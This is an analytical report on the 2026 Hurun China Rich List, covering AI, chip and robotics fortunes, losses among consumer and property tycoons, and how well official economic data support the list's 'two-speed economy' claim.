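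The rule came eleven weeks after Hurun's snapshot and nearly a week after reports of ByteDance's latest buyback offer. Some investors may have expected the rule, but neither valuation could reflect how the United States will apply it. If it grants few licences, ByteDance will have to train its next models with fewer of the best chips and could miss even Zhang's target of 2029 or 2030.

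## The other AI and chip fortunes on the list

The export restrictions that keep ByteDance short of advanced chips have helped enrich China's chipmakers. Chip firms took seven of the top ten places in Hurun's January 2026 ranking of China's top 50 AI companies, according to Xinhua's *China's AI chip firms lead 2025 top 50 ranking* (2026). Hoogewerf attributed this partly to the tighter American limits, which had sped up China's efforts to produce its own computing power. By October the Rich List included many kinds of AI and chip fortunes, from those of model makers to that of a Taiwanese family whose company makes server rails. Many of these fortunes are easier to value than Zhang's because the companies are publicly traded, but they can also change much faster.

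### What Hurun counts as an AI fortune

Hurun counts a fortune as an AI fortune if AI is the main focus of the person's business. About 160 people, or 10.4% of the 2026 list, qualify, 证券时报 reported, while nobody qualified on any list up to 2019. The earlier zero partly reflects how Hurun classified people. Zhang was on the 2019 list, and ByteDance was already using AI to choose what people watched, so Hurun must have put him in another category.

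Hurun's January ranking of AI companies used a narrower definition, covering firms whose core business is AI computing power or algorithms, according to Beijing Evening News' *Beijing Leads in China's Top 50 AI Companies List* (2026). Cambricon came first at 630 billion yuan. ByteDance, worth about 2.7 trillion yuan on Hurun's figures that month, would have come first if Hurun had counted it as an AI company. A company can gain from AI without AI being its core business, but Hurun left ByteDance out of the ranking nine months before Hoogewerf credited AI with almost all of Zhang's gain.

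Chips and robotics overlap with the AI count. Semiconductors are one of Hurun's industry categories and account for 6.9% of the names on the list, or about 105 people. AI and robotics seem to be themes that cut across those categories, so a maker of AI chips could be counted under both semiconductors and AI. Nearly 80 people have robotics fortunes. If none of them is also a chip owner, the three groups together contain between 180 and 340 people, or 12% to 22% of the list. 东方财富网's *《2026胡润百富榜》出炉* (2026) reported that Hoogewerf described robots as AI with a physical body, but the robotics group also includes the founders of DJI, which makes drones, and Ecovacs, which makes robot vacuum cleaners.

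A still broader group of industries took no more of the top places than a year earlier, though the names changed. In 2026, according to Liu, five of the top ten and 60% of the top 100 made their money in fields such as AI, semiconductors, robotics and new energy. *Hurun rich list mirrors nation's innovative forte* (Shi, 2025) reports that Hurun gave the same proportions a year earlier for "new quality productive forces", the government's term for advanced industries.

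Hoogewerf was much less enthusiastic about AI in March 2026, when Hurun published its global list. According to a summary of his remarks in China Speakers Bureau's *Rupert Hoogewerf*, AI had been "sluggish" as a source of wealth in China, and only two of the new Chinese billionaires were directly linked to it. In July, The Economist's *China’s mysterious new billionaires are richer, younger and more mysterious than ever* still found only three AI fortunes among the young billionaires on Hurun's list, compared with seven from video games. The October figure of 160 is higher partly because it uses a looser definition and a lower wealth threshold, and includes people who were already rich. But some of the increase was real, because several of the largest AI-related companies listed on stock exchanges between January and August.

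### Along the supply chain

The table lists Hurun's figures for some of the best-known AI and chip fortunes, as reported by 新浪财经 and 巴九灵. The Lin family's total is calculated from its reported gain of 104 billion yuan.

| Business | Person or family | Company | Fortune (billion yuan) | Change in a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI models | Liang Wenfeng | DeepSeek | 280 | new |
| AI models | Yang Zhilin | Moonshot | 47 | +544% |
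| AI models | Liu Debing | Zhipu | 39.5 | new |
| AI models | Tang Jie | Zhipu | 27.5 | new |
| AI models | Yan Junjie | MiniMax | 22.5 | new |
| AI chips | Chen Tianshi | Cambricon | 205 | +14% |
| AI chips | Chen Weiliang | MetaX | 37.5 | new |
| Memory chips | Zhu Yiming | CXMT and GigaDevice | 109 | +808% |
| Optical parts | Wang Weixiu and his son Xiaodong | Innolight | not given | +82 billion |
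| Data centres | Zhou Chaonan | Range Intelligent | 62 | +43% |
| Server rails | Lin Tsung-chi and family | King Slide | about 135 | +335% |
| Robots | Wang Xingxing | Unitree | 69.5 | new |
| Drones | Wang Tao | DJI | 110 | not given |

Liang's fortune, the largest in the table, comes from DeepSeek, which is unlisted. Hoogewerf valued the company at more than $50 billion, or about 336 billion yuan, so Liang's 280 billion implies a stake of up to 83%. That fits Hoogewerf's statement in March 2025, reported in Shine's *Latest wealth ranking reflects the power of AI*, that Liang held more than 80% of the company. Three other people from DeepSeek joined the list. If they own little else, each must hold at least 1.5% of the company to have reached 5 billion yuan.

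Hurun left Liang off its October 2025 list because he had talked of not commercialising DeepSeek. Yet in March of that year it had valued his fortune at 33 billion yuan on its global list, according to The Standard's *DeepSeek founder debuts on Hurun Global Rich List above OpenAI counterpart*. By early 2026 he was worth around $11.5 billion, or about 80 billion yuan, according to the Thai newspaper Thairath. A founder's reluctance to make money is a good reason to value a company cautiously, but the shares still have value because he could change his mind or sell them.

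The omission also makes the growth of the 2026 list look faster. All 280 billion yuan of Liang's fortune counts as new wealth, about 13% of the list's total increase, though he had clearly built up some of it before September 2025. If Hurun had kept him on the 2025 list at its March estimate, his gain would have been 247 billion yuan, still the largest on the list.

Yan Junjie of MiniMax and Liu Debing of Zhipu were the two new AI billionaires on the March global list, with $3.6 billion and $1.2 billion, according to China Speakers Bureau. By September Liu's fortune had grown nearly fivefold, to about $5.9 billion, while Yan's had slipped to about $3.3 billion. Both companies sell language models, so general enthusiasm for AI can't explain the difference, and investors evidently distinguish between model makers.

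Chen Tianshi of Cambricon made most of his fortune before the period the 2026 list covers. His wealth grew fivefold to 180 billion yuan on the 2025 list, according to Shi, and then by only 25 billion, or 14%, on the 2026 list. He still moved from 18th place to tenth, largely because people above him got poorer. Colin Huang, the founder of the shopping company Pinduoduo, lost 112 billion yuan and finished just behind him.

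Cambricon makes AI processors that are an alternative to Nvidia's. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026), an account of China's main AI conference, reports that Chinese labs still want more of the best foreign chips but have reorganised their work around the shortage. This takes engineering time, because a lab has to adapt its models to domestic chips. Labs that have done this work may be slower to switch back to Nvidia if the restrictions ease, so demand for Chinese chips is probably more durable than if it came from the shortage alone.

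Zhu Yiming, the founder of the memory chip maker CXMT, has 109 billion yuan, less than a sixth of Zhang's fortune. CXMT listed in July, and its market value briefly reached 4 trillion yuan, more than Hurun's valuation of ByteDance. Part of Zhu's fortune comes from his other chip company, GigaDevice, but even the full amount is less than 3% of CXMT's peak market value.

Memory makers also benefited from a sharp rise in chip prices in the summer of 2026, which Hoogewerf called a supercycle. The fortune of the couple who own Techwinsemi, a maker of memory modules, nearly tripled. Such gains are vulnerable because memory prices tend to fall when manufacturers add factories. Innolight makes the optical modules that carry data between machines in data centres, and Range Intelligent runs such centres, so their owners' wealth depends more directly on how long companies such as ByteDance keep building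 them.

The Taiwanese fortunes on the list need a different explanation, because the companies behind them probably owe much of their growth to American data centres. King Slide makes the rails that let technicians slide servers in and out of racks, and its founder's family made the third-largest gain on the list, excluding newcomers. The wealth of the family behind MediaTek, a chip designer, rose by 151%, and that of Morris Chang, the 95-year-old founder of the chipmaker TSMC, rose by 64%. TechNews's *AI 熱潮帶動，日月光張虔生兄弟首登富比士台灣首富* (2026) reports that Forbes found a similar boom in June, when AI demand had lifted the combined wealth of Taiwan's 50 richest people by 56% to $308 billion. The Taiwanese fortunes on Hurun's list count towards its "two-speed economy", but their gains are weak evidence about the economy of mainland China.

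In robotics, the Yuan family of Dongshan Precision gained 73 billion yuan, which 巴九灵 attributes to robot parts. That gain is more than the fortune of Unitree's founder, the best-known newcomer in the industry. Hardware also helps explain the geography of the list. Shenzhen, a manufacturing centre, gained 30 names and took first place with 177. Beijing lost six, even though it is home to 19 of Hurun's top 50 AI companies, including Cambricon, Zhipu and Moonshot.

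### How quickly the prices move

Wang Xingxing's fortune nearly halved between Unitree's August listing and Hurun's 1 September snapshot, from more than 130 billion yuan to 69.5 billion. Investors valued the company at up to 440 billion yuan on its first day of trading. If his stake didn't change, Unitree's market value had dropped to about 235 billion by then. Hurun ranked him 78th, but at the August peak he would have been ahead of Zhu, who is 39th.

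Taiwan's top-ranked fortune changed repeatedly. Forbes ranked the Chang brothers of ASE, a chip packaging company, first in June. Its live ranking later put Lin first with more than $20 billion, according to the Taiwanese broadcaster SETN. By the end of September, Bloomberg put Barry Lam of the server maker Quanta first with $16.9 billion and Lin second with $16.4 billion, according to 黃 (2026) in *台灣9人躋身全球500大富豪 林百里登台灣首富、他身家暴增110億美元*. Hurun's figures imply about $20 billion for the Lin family on 1 September. Bloomberg's figure may be lower because the shares fell during the month or because it counted Lin's own holding rather than the family's.

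Shares have moved unevenly since Hurun's snapshot. Hurun said AI wealth had grown further by the time it published the list, but on publication day the STAR 50, an index of large companies on Shanghai's technology board, fell 4%, according to a market headline beside 每日经济新闻's *2026胡润百富榜* (2026). Zhipu rose 9% the same day. Two big state banks reached record highs, and the liquor maker Kweichow Moutai was the only share still priced above 1,000 yuan. These moves suggest that some investors were shifting money from technology into safer companies, though one day of trading is too little to establish a trend.

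### Testing the 56%

According to Hurun, the ten people with the largest gains, newcomers included, contributed 56% of the list's 2.1 trillion yuan increase. That is about 1.18 trillion yuan. 凤凰网科技's *张一鸣以6700亿元登顶中国首富，刷新中国首富财富纪录* (2026) gives their combined gain as "more than 900 billion", which would be only 43% of the increase if the gain were close to 900 billion. The lower figure probably leaves out newcomers such as Liang.

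The 56% is a share of the net increase, after losses, so it overstates the ten's dominance. Suppose one person gains 10 billion yuan, another gains 5 billion and a third loses 12 billion. The net increase is 3 billion. The first person's gain is more than three times that, but only two-thirds of all gains.

Published losses allow a rough correction. Lei Jun of Xiaomi, Zhong, Ma, Huang and the family of Pop Mart's founder Wang Ning together lost about 600 billion yuan. Adding that back raises total gains to at least 2.7 trillion yuan and lowers the ten largest gainers' share to 44% or less. Another 167 people dropped off the list. Each had at least 5 billion yuan in 2025, so their departure removed at least 835 billion from the total. After adding that back too, the ten account for at most a third of the wealth that came onto the list.

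The true share must be even lower, because hundreds of other people lost money. If the 740 or so people whose fortunes fell or stayed flat lost an average of 1 billion yuan each, the share would be about 28%. All these figures follow Hurun in treating a newcomer's entire fortune as a gain. Ten of the 1,529 people still took a large share, but it was probably between a quarter and a third rather than more than half.

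Not all of the ten made their gains from AI. Chen Jianhua and Fan Hongwei of Hengli gained 112 billion yuan, about a tenth of the combined total. Their group started in textiles and chemicals and entered shipbuilding only four years ago. It won orders for very large oil tankers, then took the shipbuilding business public through a backdoor listing, in which a private company takes over one that is already listed. The listed company's value passed 200 billion yuan at one point. The couple's fortune grew 59%, from about 190 billion yuan. Yicai reported that it nearly tripled from 112 billion, but that figure was the gain.

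Other makers of heavy equipment also did well. The fortune of Sun Weijie of Jereh, which makes machinery for oil and gas fields, rose by 141%, and that of Ren Yuanlin of Yangzijiang Shipbuilding rose by 68%. Both prospered in traditional manufacturing, which Hoogewerf put on the losing side of his two-speed economy. He also said that selling abroad separated rising fortunes from falling ones, and overseas sales explain these two gains better than AI does.

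AI still seems to have been the largest source of new wealth on the list. Leaving out Wang Tao, the people in the table above together added about 840 billion yuan, more than seven times Hengli's gain. That total excludes Zhang's 200 billion, so Hoogewerf's claim about the whole list doesn't depend on how much of Zhang's gain came from AI. However, Liang's gain makes up a third of the 840 billion, so the claim relies heavily on the value of his company, which has no market price.

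### The trillion-yuan forecast

Hurun expects China to have three people with a trillion yuan each (about $150 billion) within five years, and ten within ten years. This is more optimistic than its forecast a year earlier, which according to Shi was for the first such fortune in three to five years. The list's combined wealth had jumped 42% in the year before that earlier forecast, but growth has since slowed to 7%.

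Hoogewerf named Liang, Chen, Wang and Yang among those with the potential to become China's richest person. The next table shows how fast some of the candidates' fortunes would have to grow to reach a trillion yuan in exactly five years.

| Person | Fortune in 2026 (billion yuan) | Growth needed each year |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang Yiming | 670 | 8.3% |
| Zhong Shanshan | 410 | 19.5% |
| Zeng Yuqun | 385 | 21% |
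| Liang Wenfeng | 280 | 29% |
| Chen Tianshi | 205 | 37% |
| Wang Xingxing | 69.5 | 70% |
| Yang Zhilin | 47 | 84% |

Zhang could plausibly get there. With a 20.3% stake, he would need ByteDance to be worth about 4.9 trillion yuan, or $730 billion at September's exchange rate. That is not far above the $600 billion valuation private investors reportedly gave it in April. At ByteDance's own buyback price, his stake is worth less, about 546 billion yuan, and would need to grow by nearly 13% a year.

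Finding two more people is much harder. The third-largest fortune on the list fell from 465 billion yuan in 2025 to 385 billion in 2026, and it would now have to grow by 21% a year for five years. Gains of that size are common on Hurun's lists over one year but much rarer over five, because a share price that has multiplied usually already reflects high expectations. Someone could still rise from far down the list, as Liang did. The prediction of three looks extrapolated from recent winners, and it would require the AI boom to continue without a serious fall in share prices.

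### Whether Chinese AI shares are a bubble

Some of the valuations behind the list are hard to defend on current earnings. The 608 companies on Shanghai's STAR Market that had reported by the end of April made a combined net profit of 58.6 billion yuan in 2025, according to the Shanghai Stock Exchange's *New Core Arena, Hard-Tech Future* (2026). Cambricon, at close to $100 billion, is worth about 11 times that combined profit, and CXMT at its peak was worth 68 times that profit.

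Those companies' profits grew 26.6% in 2025 and their revenue 10.3%. They also spent 189 billion yuan on research, more than three times their net profit. Someone who believes in that research can argue that profit understates the companies' value. This argument is reasonable for a young chipmaker, but people could use it to justify almost any price, since the benefits of research are uncertain and rivals are doing it too.

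King Slide is a useful test because it already makes a lot of money. It earned 110.96 Taiwan dollars per share in the first half of 2026 and 50.24 in July alone, according to 黃. SETN reported that its shares had passed 10,000 Taiwan dollars. That price was about 45 times annual earnings at the first-half rate, which is expensive, but only about 17 times at July's rate, which is ordinary. Whether the shares were a good buy depended on whether July was the start of a new normal or customers were just rushing to stock up.

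There are early signs that growth may not continue everywhere. At the end of October, 东方财富网 carried a report that third-quarter results had lost momentum at Victory Giant, which makes circuit boards for AI servers. Suppliers are especially exposed to a slowdown because they sell equipment for data centres under construction. If ByteDance and its competitors kept spending the same amount each year, many suppliers' sales would stop growing.

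The best argument against a general bubble is that the wider market has been fairly calm. The main Shanghai and Shenzhen indexes rose by less than 10% in the year to 1 September, after gains of 36% and 54% the year before. In March 2026 UBS Securities expected a gradually rising "slow bull" market, according to the Forbes text reposted as QOSHE's *The 10 Richest Chinese Billionaires 2026* (2026), because earnings would improve as the government discouraged price wars in businesses such as electric cars and food delivery. This reasoning supports Chinese shares in general but does little to justify the price of a chipmaker or a robot company.

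An index can also stay steady while one part of the market is in a bubble. The same pattern appears worldwide, where about 100 technology fortunes among the 500 largest grew by $845 billion in the first nine months of 2026 while the other 400 or so shrank by $62 billion, according to Bloomberg figures that 黃 reported. Chinese AI shares would therefore probably fall if American investors lost confidence in AI, even if Chinese companies were doing well.

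Export restrictions give Chinese chipmakers some protection that their American counterparts lack. The US rule of November 2026 on renting chips abroad should send more business to companies such as Cambricon and MetaX. But the rule also makes it harder for their customers, the Chinese model makers, to train competitive products. The risk is greatest for companies such as DeepSeek and Moonshot, whose valuations assume large future sales. A fall in their value would also be slow to show on a rich list, because neither company is publicly traded.

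## Falling consumer and property fortunes, and the official economic data

Official statistics show a wide gap between technology and property, consistent with Hoogewerf's phrase "two-speed economy". But the 911 fortunes that fell or stood still included technology fortunes too. Three of the five largest losses Hurun reported came from technology companies, and at least three of the five followed enormous gains in 2025.

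### Who dropped off

According to 巴九灵, 167 people dropped off the list, 129 more than the year before. That means only about 38 dropped off in 2025, when a surge in share prices kept many weaker fortunes above the threshold. Hurun says the main reason for the departures was falling share prices, and that property and consumer goods lost the most people.

The next table converts Hurun's percentages into rough headcounts. The 2025 shares come from *中国亿万富豪，有点不一样了……* (2026) by TOP创新区研究院, a Chinese research organization, and the 2026 shares come from 证券时报.

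| Industry | Share of names, 2025 | Share of names, 2026 | People, 2025 | People, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial products | 16.5% | 18.5% | 237 | 283 |
| Consumer goods | 10.3% | 9.7% | 148 | 148 |
| Health | 9.8% | 8.3% | 141 | 127 |
| Property | 6.4% | below 6.4% | 92 | fewer than 98 |

The number of people with consumer-goods fortunes hardly changed. Their share of the names fell because the list got longer, but their share of the wealth also fell, by 1.7 percentage points, so they mostly got poorer rather than dropping off the list. Health lost about 14 people, even though Hurun named innovative drugs among the year's rising industries. Industrial products gained about 46, which fits poorly with the idea that manufacturing is among the losing sectors, although much of the growth came from electronic components, car parts and robots.

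### Property's long decline

Wang Jianlin, chairman of the property and entertainment group Dalian Wanda, topped the list in 2016 as China's richest person, with $32.1 billion, according to Fortune (2016). Mainland developers once took about 30 of the top 100 places, TOP创新区研究院 notes, but by 2025 only Wu Yajun was left. In 2026 the top 100 had no mainland developers for the first time, and its only property fortunes belonged to Hong Kong landlord families, Hoogewerf told AP.

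The worst of the fall in property fortunes came early. Barrett reported that in 2021 the top ten had no property tycoon for the first time since the list began, after the government stopped heavily indebted developers from taking out new loans. Xu Jiayin of Evergrande, a former number one, fell from fifth to 70th that year. He is now in prison and off the list, according to 凤凰网. Yao Zhenhua of Baoneng, whom Fortune described in 2016 as a new challenger to Wang, is also off the list.

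Two other people who were once China's richest, Li Hejun and Huang Guangyu, have also disappeared from the rankings. Li made his money from solar power and Huang from electronics shops. 巴九灵 blames such falls on heavy debt, overexpansion, industry cycles and poor management, which have little to do with AI.

TOP创新区研究院 explains the change with a theory that the economist William Baumol published in 1990. Baumol assumed that a society's supply of ambitious entrepreneurs is roughly constant, and that policy affects what they do by changing which activities pay best. On this view, support for advanced industry and limits on developers' debt moved talented people from property to technology. That may be true of newcomers, but most of the old developers lost their money and few became chipmakers.

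Property therefore explains why the 2026 list looks so different from the 2016 list, but little of the change since 2025. With only one mainland developer left in the top 100, hardly any very large property fortunes remained to fall.

### The largest losses

The table shows the five biggest losses Hurun reported. The losses for Lei, Zhong, Ma and Wang come from 凤凰网科技, and Huang's comes from 巴九灵. Each 2025 fortune is the 2026 fortune plus the loss, except for Lei and Wang, whose 2026 fortunes are calculated from their 2025 ones.

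| Person | Company | 2025 (billion yuan) | 2026 (billion yuan) | Loss (billion yuan) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lei Jun | Xiaomi: phones, cars, appliances | 326 | 169 | 157 | −48% |
| Zhong Shanshan | Nongfu Spring, Wantai | 530 | 410 | 120 | −23% |
| Ma Huateng | Tencent | 465 | 346 | 119 | −26% |
| Colin Huang | PDD (Pinduoduo, Temu) | 314 | 202 | 112 | −36% |
| Wang Ning and family | Pop Mart: toys | 182 | 87.5 | 94.5 | −52% |

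Lei, Ma and Huang run or founded technology companies, and their 388 billion yuan makes up nearly two-thirds of the total. Xiaomi and PDD depend on shoppers, so Hoogewerf can reasonably count them as consumer companies. Tencent is harder to classify that way because it develops its own AI models and, according to a Bloomberg report cited by 凤凰网, is one of the main investors in a 100-billion-yuan funding round for DeepSeek. Hurun describes Tencent's games, advertising and financial technology as steady and attributes Ma's loss to lower valuations in Hong Kong. If investors were rewarding Chinese internet companies for AI in general, Ma's fortune should have grown.

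AI may have contributed to Lei's loss. Xiaomi buys memory chips, and the price rise that enriched CXMT's founder probably raised Xiaomi's costs. Chinese shoppers were still buying phones, and retail sales of communications equipment rose 18.1% in the first nine months of 2026, although higher prices may account for part of the increase.

Several of the losers had made very large gains the year before. Lei gained 196 billion yuan, the most of anyone on the 2025 list, according to City News Service, and Zhong gained 190 billion, Xu reported. In 2026, Lei lost 80% of that gain and Zhong lost 63% of his. Wang's wealth had risen sixfold during the craze for Pop Mart's Labubu dolls, according to a 2025 report reprinted by BCCCI.

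Hoogewerf himself called the losses a rational correction after a very fast rise, not a real fall to a low level, according to 凤凰网科技. This fits poorly with his other account, in which the same people lost money because they were in the slow half of the economy, since a share price that has risen too far can correct even when the business is not weak.

Over the two years from 2024, however, Zhang's fortune grew by 91%, Lei's by 30% and Zhong's by 21%, while that of Wang, the toymaker, roughly tripled. 新浪财经 reported that Hoogewerf also pointed to new consumer billionaires of the past two years, including the founders of the tea chains Chagee and HeyTea and the jeweller Laopu Gold.

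### Zhong's loss and Wantai

Hurun blames Wantai for Zhong's loss and says his bottled-water business is sound. The figures in 界面新闻's *财富一年缩水1200亿！钟睒睒从首富滑落至第二* (2026) make that explanation very hard to accept.

Zhong controls about 71% of Wantai. The company was worth 30.1 billion yuan in late October, after its shares had fallen more than 40% since the start of the year. It must have been worth a little over 50 billion yuan in January, so the fall cut the value of Zhong's stake by about 15 billion. To account for the whole 120 billion, Wantai would have had to be worth about 200 billion yuan in September 2025 and then lose three-quarters of that in four months.

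Nongfu Spring matters far more to Zhong's fortune. He controls about 84% of the company, and at its market value of HK$458.9 billion, that stake is worth about 330 billion yuan, or 80% of his wealth. The Hong Kong dollar is pegged to the US dollar, which lost about 6% against the yuan between the two snapshot dates. Even if Nongfu's share price hadn't moved, the stake would have lost about 20 billion yuan on Hurun's list, more than he seems to have lost on Wantai in 2026.

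Together these account for perhaps 35 billion of the 120 billion yuan. A fall of about 20% in Nongfu's shares between the two snapshots would explain the rest, but *胡润百富榜食品饮料富豪身价集体缩水 都是股价惹的祸* (栾, 2026) describes those shares as fairly steady. Wantai's shares may also have fallen sharply in late 2025, or Hurun may have lowered its estimate of Zhong's unlisted assets. Either way, Wantai looks like a minor part of the decline.

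### Shares and the businesses behind them

Almost all the leading food and drink fortunes shrank. Dongpeng, which makes energy drinks, is the oddest case. Its revenue rose 15.9% in the first half of 2026 and its profit 20.7%, yet its mainland shares had lost nearly half their value since January, and the father and son who own much of it lost 43 billion yuan. With profit up by a fifth and the share price down by about half, investors were paying almost 60% less for each yuan of earnings. Growth had slowed from earlier years, and investors would no longer pay as much as they had when it was faster.

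Shen Meng, a director of the investment firm Chanson Capital, told 栾 that an entrepreneur's wealth is only loosely connected to the business, because market mood moves share prices. Zhu Danpeng, of a food-safety association in Guangdong, gave more weight to the economy and a shortage of new products. Dongpeng's results support Shen. Pop Mart's investors had good reason to sell, which is closer to Zhu's view. On the day Hurun published the list, the company reported that third-quarter revenue had fallen by 45% to 50%, according to 巴九灵.

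Qin Yinglin and Qian Ying of Muyuan, a giant pork producer, lost 32.5 billion yuan as pork prices fell. Prices dropped 12.9% in the first nine months, according to official figures, while farmers produced 3.2% more pork. That looks more like the usual cycle of oversupply than a sign that consumers are poor.

### What the official figures show

China's economy grew 5.0% in the first quarter of 2026, 4.3% in the second and 4.5% in the third, according to the National Bureau of Statistics (NBS). Overall growth was fairly steady, but the gaps between industries widened. The table uses NBS figures throughout to compare the first nine months of 2026 with the same months of 2025. The 2025 column draws on CGTN's *China's GDP expands 5.2 percent in first three quarters, sustains stable performance* (2025) and MNI's *China's Q3 GDP Slows To 4.8% On Increased Headwinds*.

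| Measure | First nine months of 2025 | First nine months of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| GDP | +5.2% | +4.6% |
| Industrial output | +6.2% | +5.3% |
| High-tech manufacturing output | +9.6% | +14.3% |
| Exports, in yuan | +7.1% | +16.4% |
| Retail sales of goods and catering | +4.5% | +1.1% |
| All fixed-asset investment | −0.5% | −7.2% |
| Property investment | −13.9% | −20.6% |

The gap between growth in high-tech manufacturing and in retail sales widened from about 5 percentage points to 13. This is the most persuasive evidence of a two-speed economy because it doesn't depend on share prices.

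Investment by property developers fell by a fifth, but the output of the property industry fell only 0.4% in the third quarter, according to NBS data reported by EconoTimes. That output includes estate agents' fees, property management and rent, but not construction. Sales of new homes fell 13.2% by floor area, while sales of second-hand homes rose 10.7% and overtook them. Developers earn nothing from second-hand sales, so they can go bust while the wider property industry barely shrinks.

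House prices probably fell too, though the NBS sales figures are only a rough guide. The value of new homes sold dropped 13.9%, slightly more than the floor area sold, so the average price per square metre fell about 0.8%, to roughly 9,500 yuan. This average would understate the fall if buyers shifted towards expensive cities. The NBS's 70-city index is a better measure because it follows similar homes over time.

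Retail sales rose 1.1% and consumer prices 0.9%, so people bought hardly any more goods than a year earlier. But spending on services rose 5.0%, and household incomes grew 4.4% after inflation. People seem to have moved some of their spending from goods to travel, leisure and phone plans, which is bad for makers of drinks and toys but is not a collapse in consumption. Sales of goods were also being compared with a strong first half of 2025, when government trade-in subsidies had boosted them, as KPMG's *2026 outlook for top 10 macroeconomic trends* (2025) explains. Someone who replaced a fridge then did not need another in 2026.

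Hoogewerf's claim about traditional manufacturing has the least support in the official data. Industrial companies' profits rose 15.7% in the first eight months of 2026. Assuming high-tech manufacturing makes up about a sixth of industrial output, the rest of industry still grew by about 3.5%. That is slow by Chinese standards, and some branches must have shrunk, but growth in shipbuilding and machinery helped make Hengli's owners and others much richer. Companies were still cautious about the future, and investment in manufacturing fell 2.1%.

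### Exports as the dividing line

Trade figures partly support Hoogewerf's other distinction, between companies that sell abroad and those that don't. He said a third of the people on the list export. Exports grew 16.4% in the first nine months of 2026 and 29.6% in September, while domestic retail sales hardly moved. Machinery and electrical goods made up 64.3% of exports, and exports of these goods rose 23.7%.

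Exports explain more of the winners than AI does, because they include oil tankers and drones as well as chips. But they don't explain all the losers. Temu made PDD a large seller abroad and Pop Mart's dolls were popular around the world, yet both companies' founders lost a lot of money.

Strong exports also added less to economic growth than their headline rate suggests. Imports rose even faster, by 22.3%, partly because oil became more expensive. China's trade surplus therefore grew by only about 3%, to 6.5 trillion yuan. Xinhua reported that domestic demand supplied more than 70% of growth, and consumption alone nearly half. In 2025 net exports supplied 1.6 percentage points of the 5.0% growth, or about a third, according to 国家统计局's *中华人民共和国2025年国民经济和社会发展统计公报* (2026), the NBS's annual report.

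These shares imply that investment contributed at least a fifth of growth in 2026, even though fixed-asset investment fell 7.2%. Both can be true because fixed-asset investment includes spending on land, which developers have largely stopped buying, while the growth figure excludes land and includes changes in companies' stocks of goods. The fall in fixed-asset investment therefore slows the economy less than it appears to.

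### How much the stock market explains

Share prices are a simpler explanation than the economy for changes in the list's total wealth. Total wealth rose 7% in 2026, while the main Chinese indexes ranged from a 1% fall in Hong Kong to an 8% rise in Shenzhen. A year earlier, total wealth had risen 42%, the same as Hong Kong's Hang Seng index according to China Daily, and the mainland indexes had also risen sharply.

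In 2026 the list grew much more slowly, and more than four times as many people dropped off. An end to the share rally can explain both changes, but the slowdown in economic growth from 5.2% to 4.6% is too small to do so.

Part of the split between old and new fortunes also comes from where companies are listed and from the exchange rate. Tencent, Xiaomi, Pop Mart and Nongfu Spring are listed in Hong Kong, where the Hang Seng fell 1%, or nearly 7% in yuan, the currency Hurun uses to measure changes. Many of the chip and robot companies that gained value are listed in Shanghai or Shenzhen.

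None of these indexes fell nearly as much as the five biggest losers, whose declines ranged from 23% to 52%. Most of each decline was specific to the company or followed from its rise in 2025. Losers can also outnumber winners when indexes are nearly flat, because a few shares that double can offset smaller falls in most of the others. This would happen even if the whole economy were growing at one speed.

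Hurun's earlier lists are another reason for caution, because the industries where fortunes grow fastest can change within three years, much more quickly than the structure of an economy. In 2021, eight of the ten people with the fastest-growing wealth were in new energy, Barrett reported. By 2024, solar fortunes had fallen by as much as 80% from their 2021 peak and battery fortunes by half, Hoogewerf said in Asharq Al-Awsat's *Founder of TikTok Owner ByteDance Jumps to Top of China’s Rich List*. Battery fortunes have since recovered enough to put Zeng third.

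### Economists for and against

Analysts who describe China's economy as split mostly point to weak demand at home. KPMG wrote in December 2025 that investment in high-tech industry had stayed strong all year. It also wrote that the property slump was steadily shrinking household wealth, and that debts were making companies and local governments reluctant to borrow. Small business owners told AP that customers were cutting back, even as government-backed industries thrived. The NBS partly agrees. Its deputy head, Mao Shengyong, said in October that insufficient domestic demand was still a prominent problem.

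Wei Fucheng, an economist at Zhongnan University of Economics and Law, reads the same figures more favourably. He told Xinhua that new industries' support for growth was broadening beyond isolated breakthroughs. He argued that software and business services supply manufacturers with research, logistics and digital tools. If so, the fast and slow parts of the economy are more connected than the phrase "two-speed" implies. But these links help companies that sell to other businesses most, and do little for property developers with unsold flats.

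McKinsey's *China Consumption Update* gives another reason for optimism about consumers, forecasting that urbanisation and rising incomes will keep enlarging the middle class in the coming years. That could be right even if 2026 was a poor year for shops, so it is weak evidence against the two-speed description.

The description fits property best and spending on goods fairly well. It fits traditional manufacturing least well, and it explains very little about why Ma, Lei and Zhong lost money.

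### AI's share of growth and jobs

The NBS estimates that "new drivers" supplied more than 40% of China's growth in the first nine months of 2026, or at least 1.8 of the 4.6 percentage points. The group includes high-end manufacturing, the digital economy and modern services, so the figure covers much besides AI.

The growth of the two industries closest to AI gives a rough upper limit on AI's direct contribution to economic growth. Output grew 10.4% in information services and software and 14.3% in high-tech manufacturing. Assuming each industry makes up about 5% of the economy, together they added about 1.2 percentage points to growth, or about a quarter of the total. AI's direct contribution must be much smaller, because these industries also include phone networks, medicines and aircraft. The estimate leaves out any gains other industries make by using AI.

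Investment shows the boom more clearly. Spending on factories for electronic circuits rose 58.7%, on information services 20.2% and on chip plants 14.2%, and Xinhua links all three increases to the wider use of AI. A government data centre recorded a 198.7% rise in capital going into AI, humanoid robots and similar fields. These statistics closely match the rich list, since such spending enriches suppliers of AI equipment.

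Jobs figures show no sign of a boom or of mass layoffs. Urban unemployment averaged 5.2% in the first nine months, the same as a year earlier, and cities added 10.52 million jobs, 87.7% of the full-year target. These totals would be the same if AI had created as many jobs as it destroyed.

Conditions are harder for some groups than the average suggests. Asia Society's *Can Beijing Contain Public Frustration over High Inequality* puts youth unemployment at close to 20% and counts more than 200 million people in insecure gig work. It treats both as part of a broader inequality problem and does not attribute them to AI. Before Doubao had many users, young people were already struggling to find work and the property slump had eliminated many jobs in building and selling homes.

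## What academic research says about rich lists

American estate tax returns show about half as much wealth, on average, as Forbes estimated for the same people. Economists still use rich lists because household surveys miss the very rich almost entirely, and they have used Hurun's to estimate inequality in China. Research on an earlier generation of Chinese entrepreneurs found that their companies' share prices fell and investigations became more common after the entrepreneurs appeared on Hurun's list.

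### Rich lists and tax records

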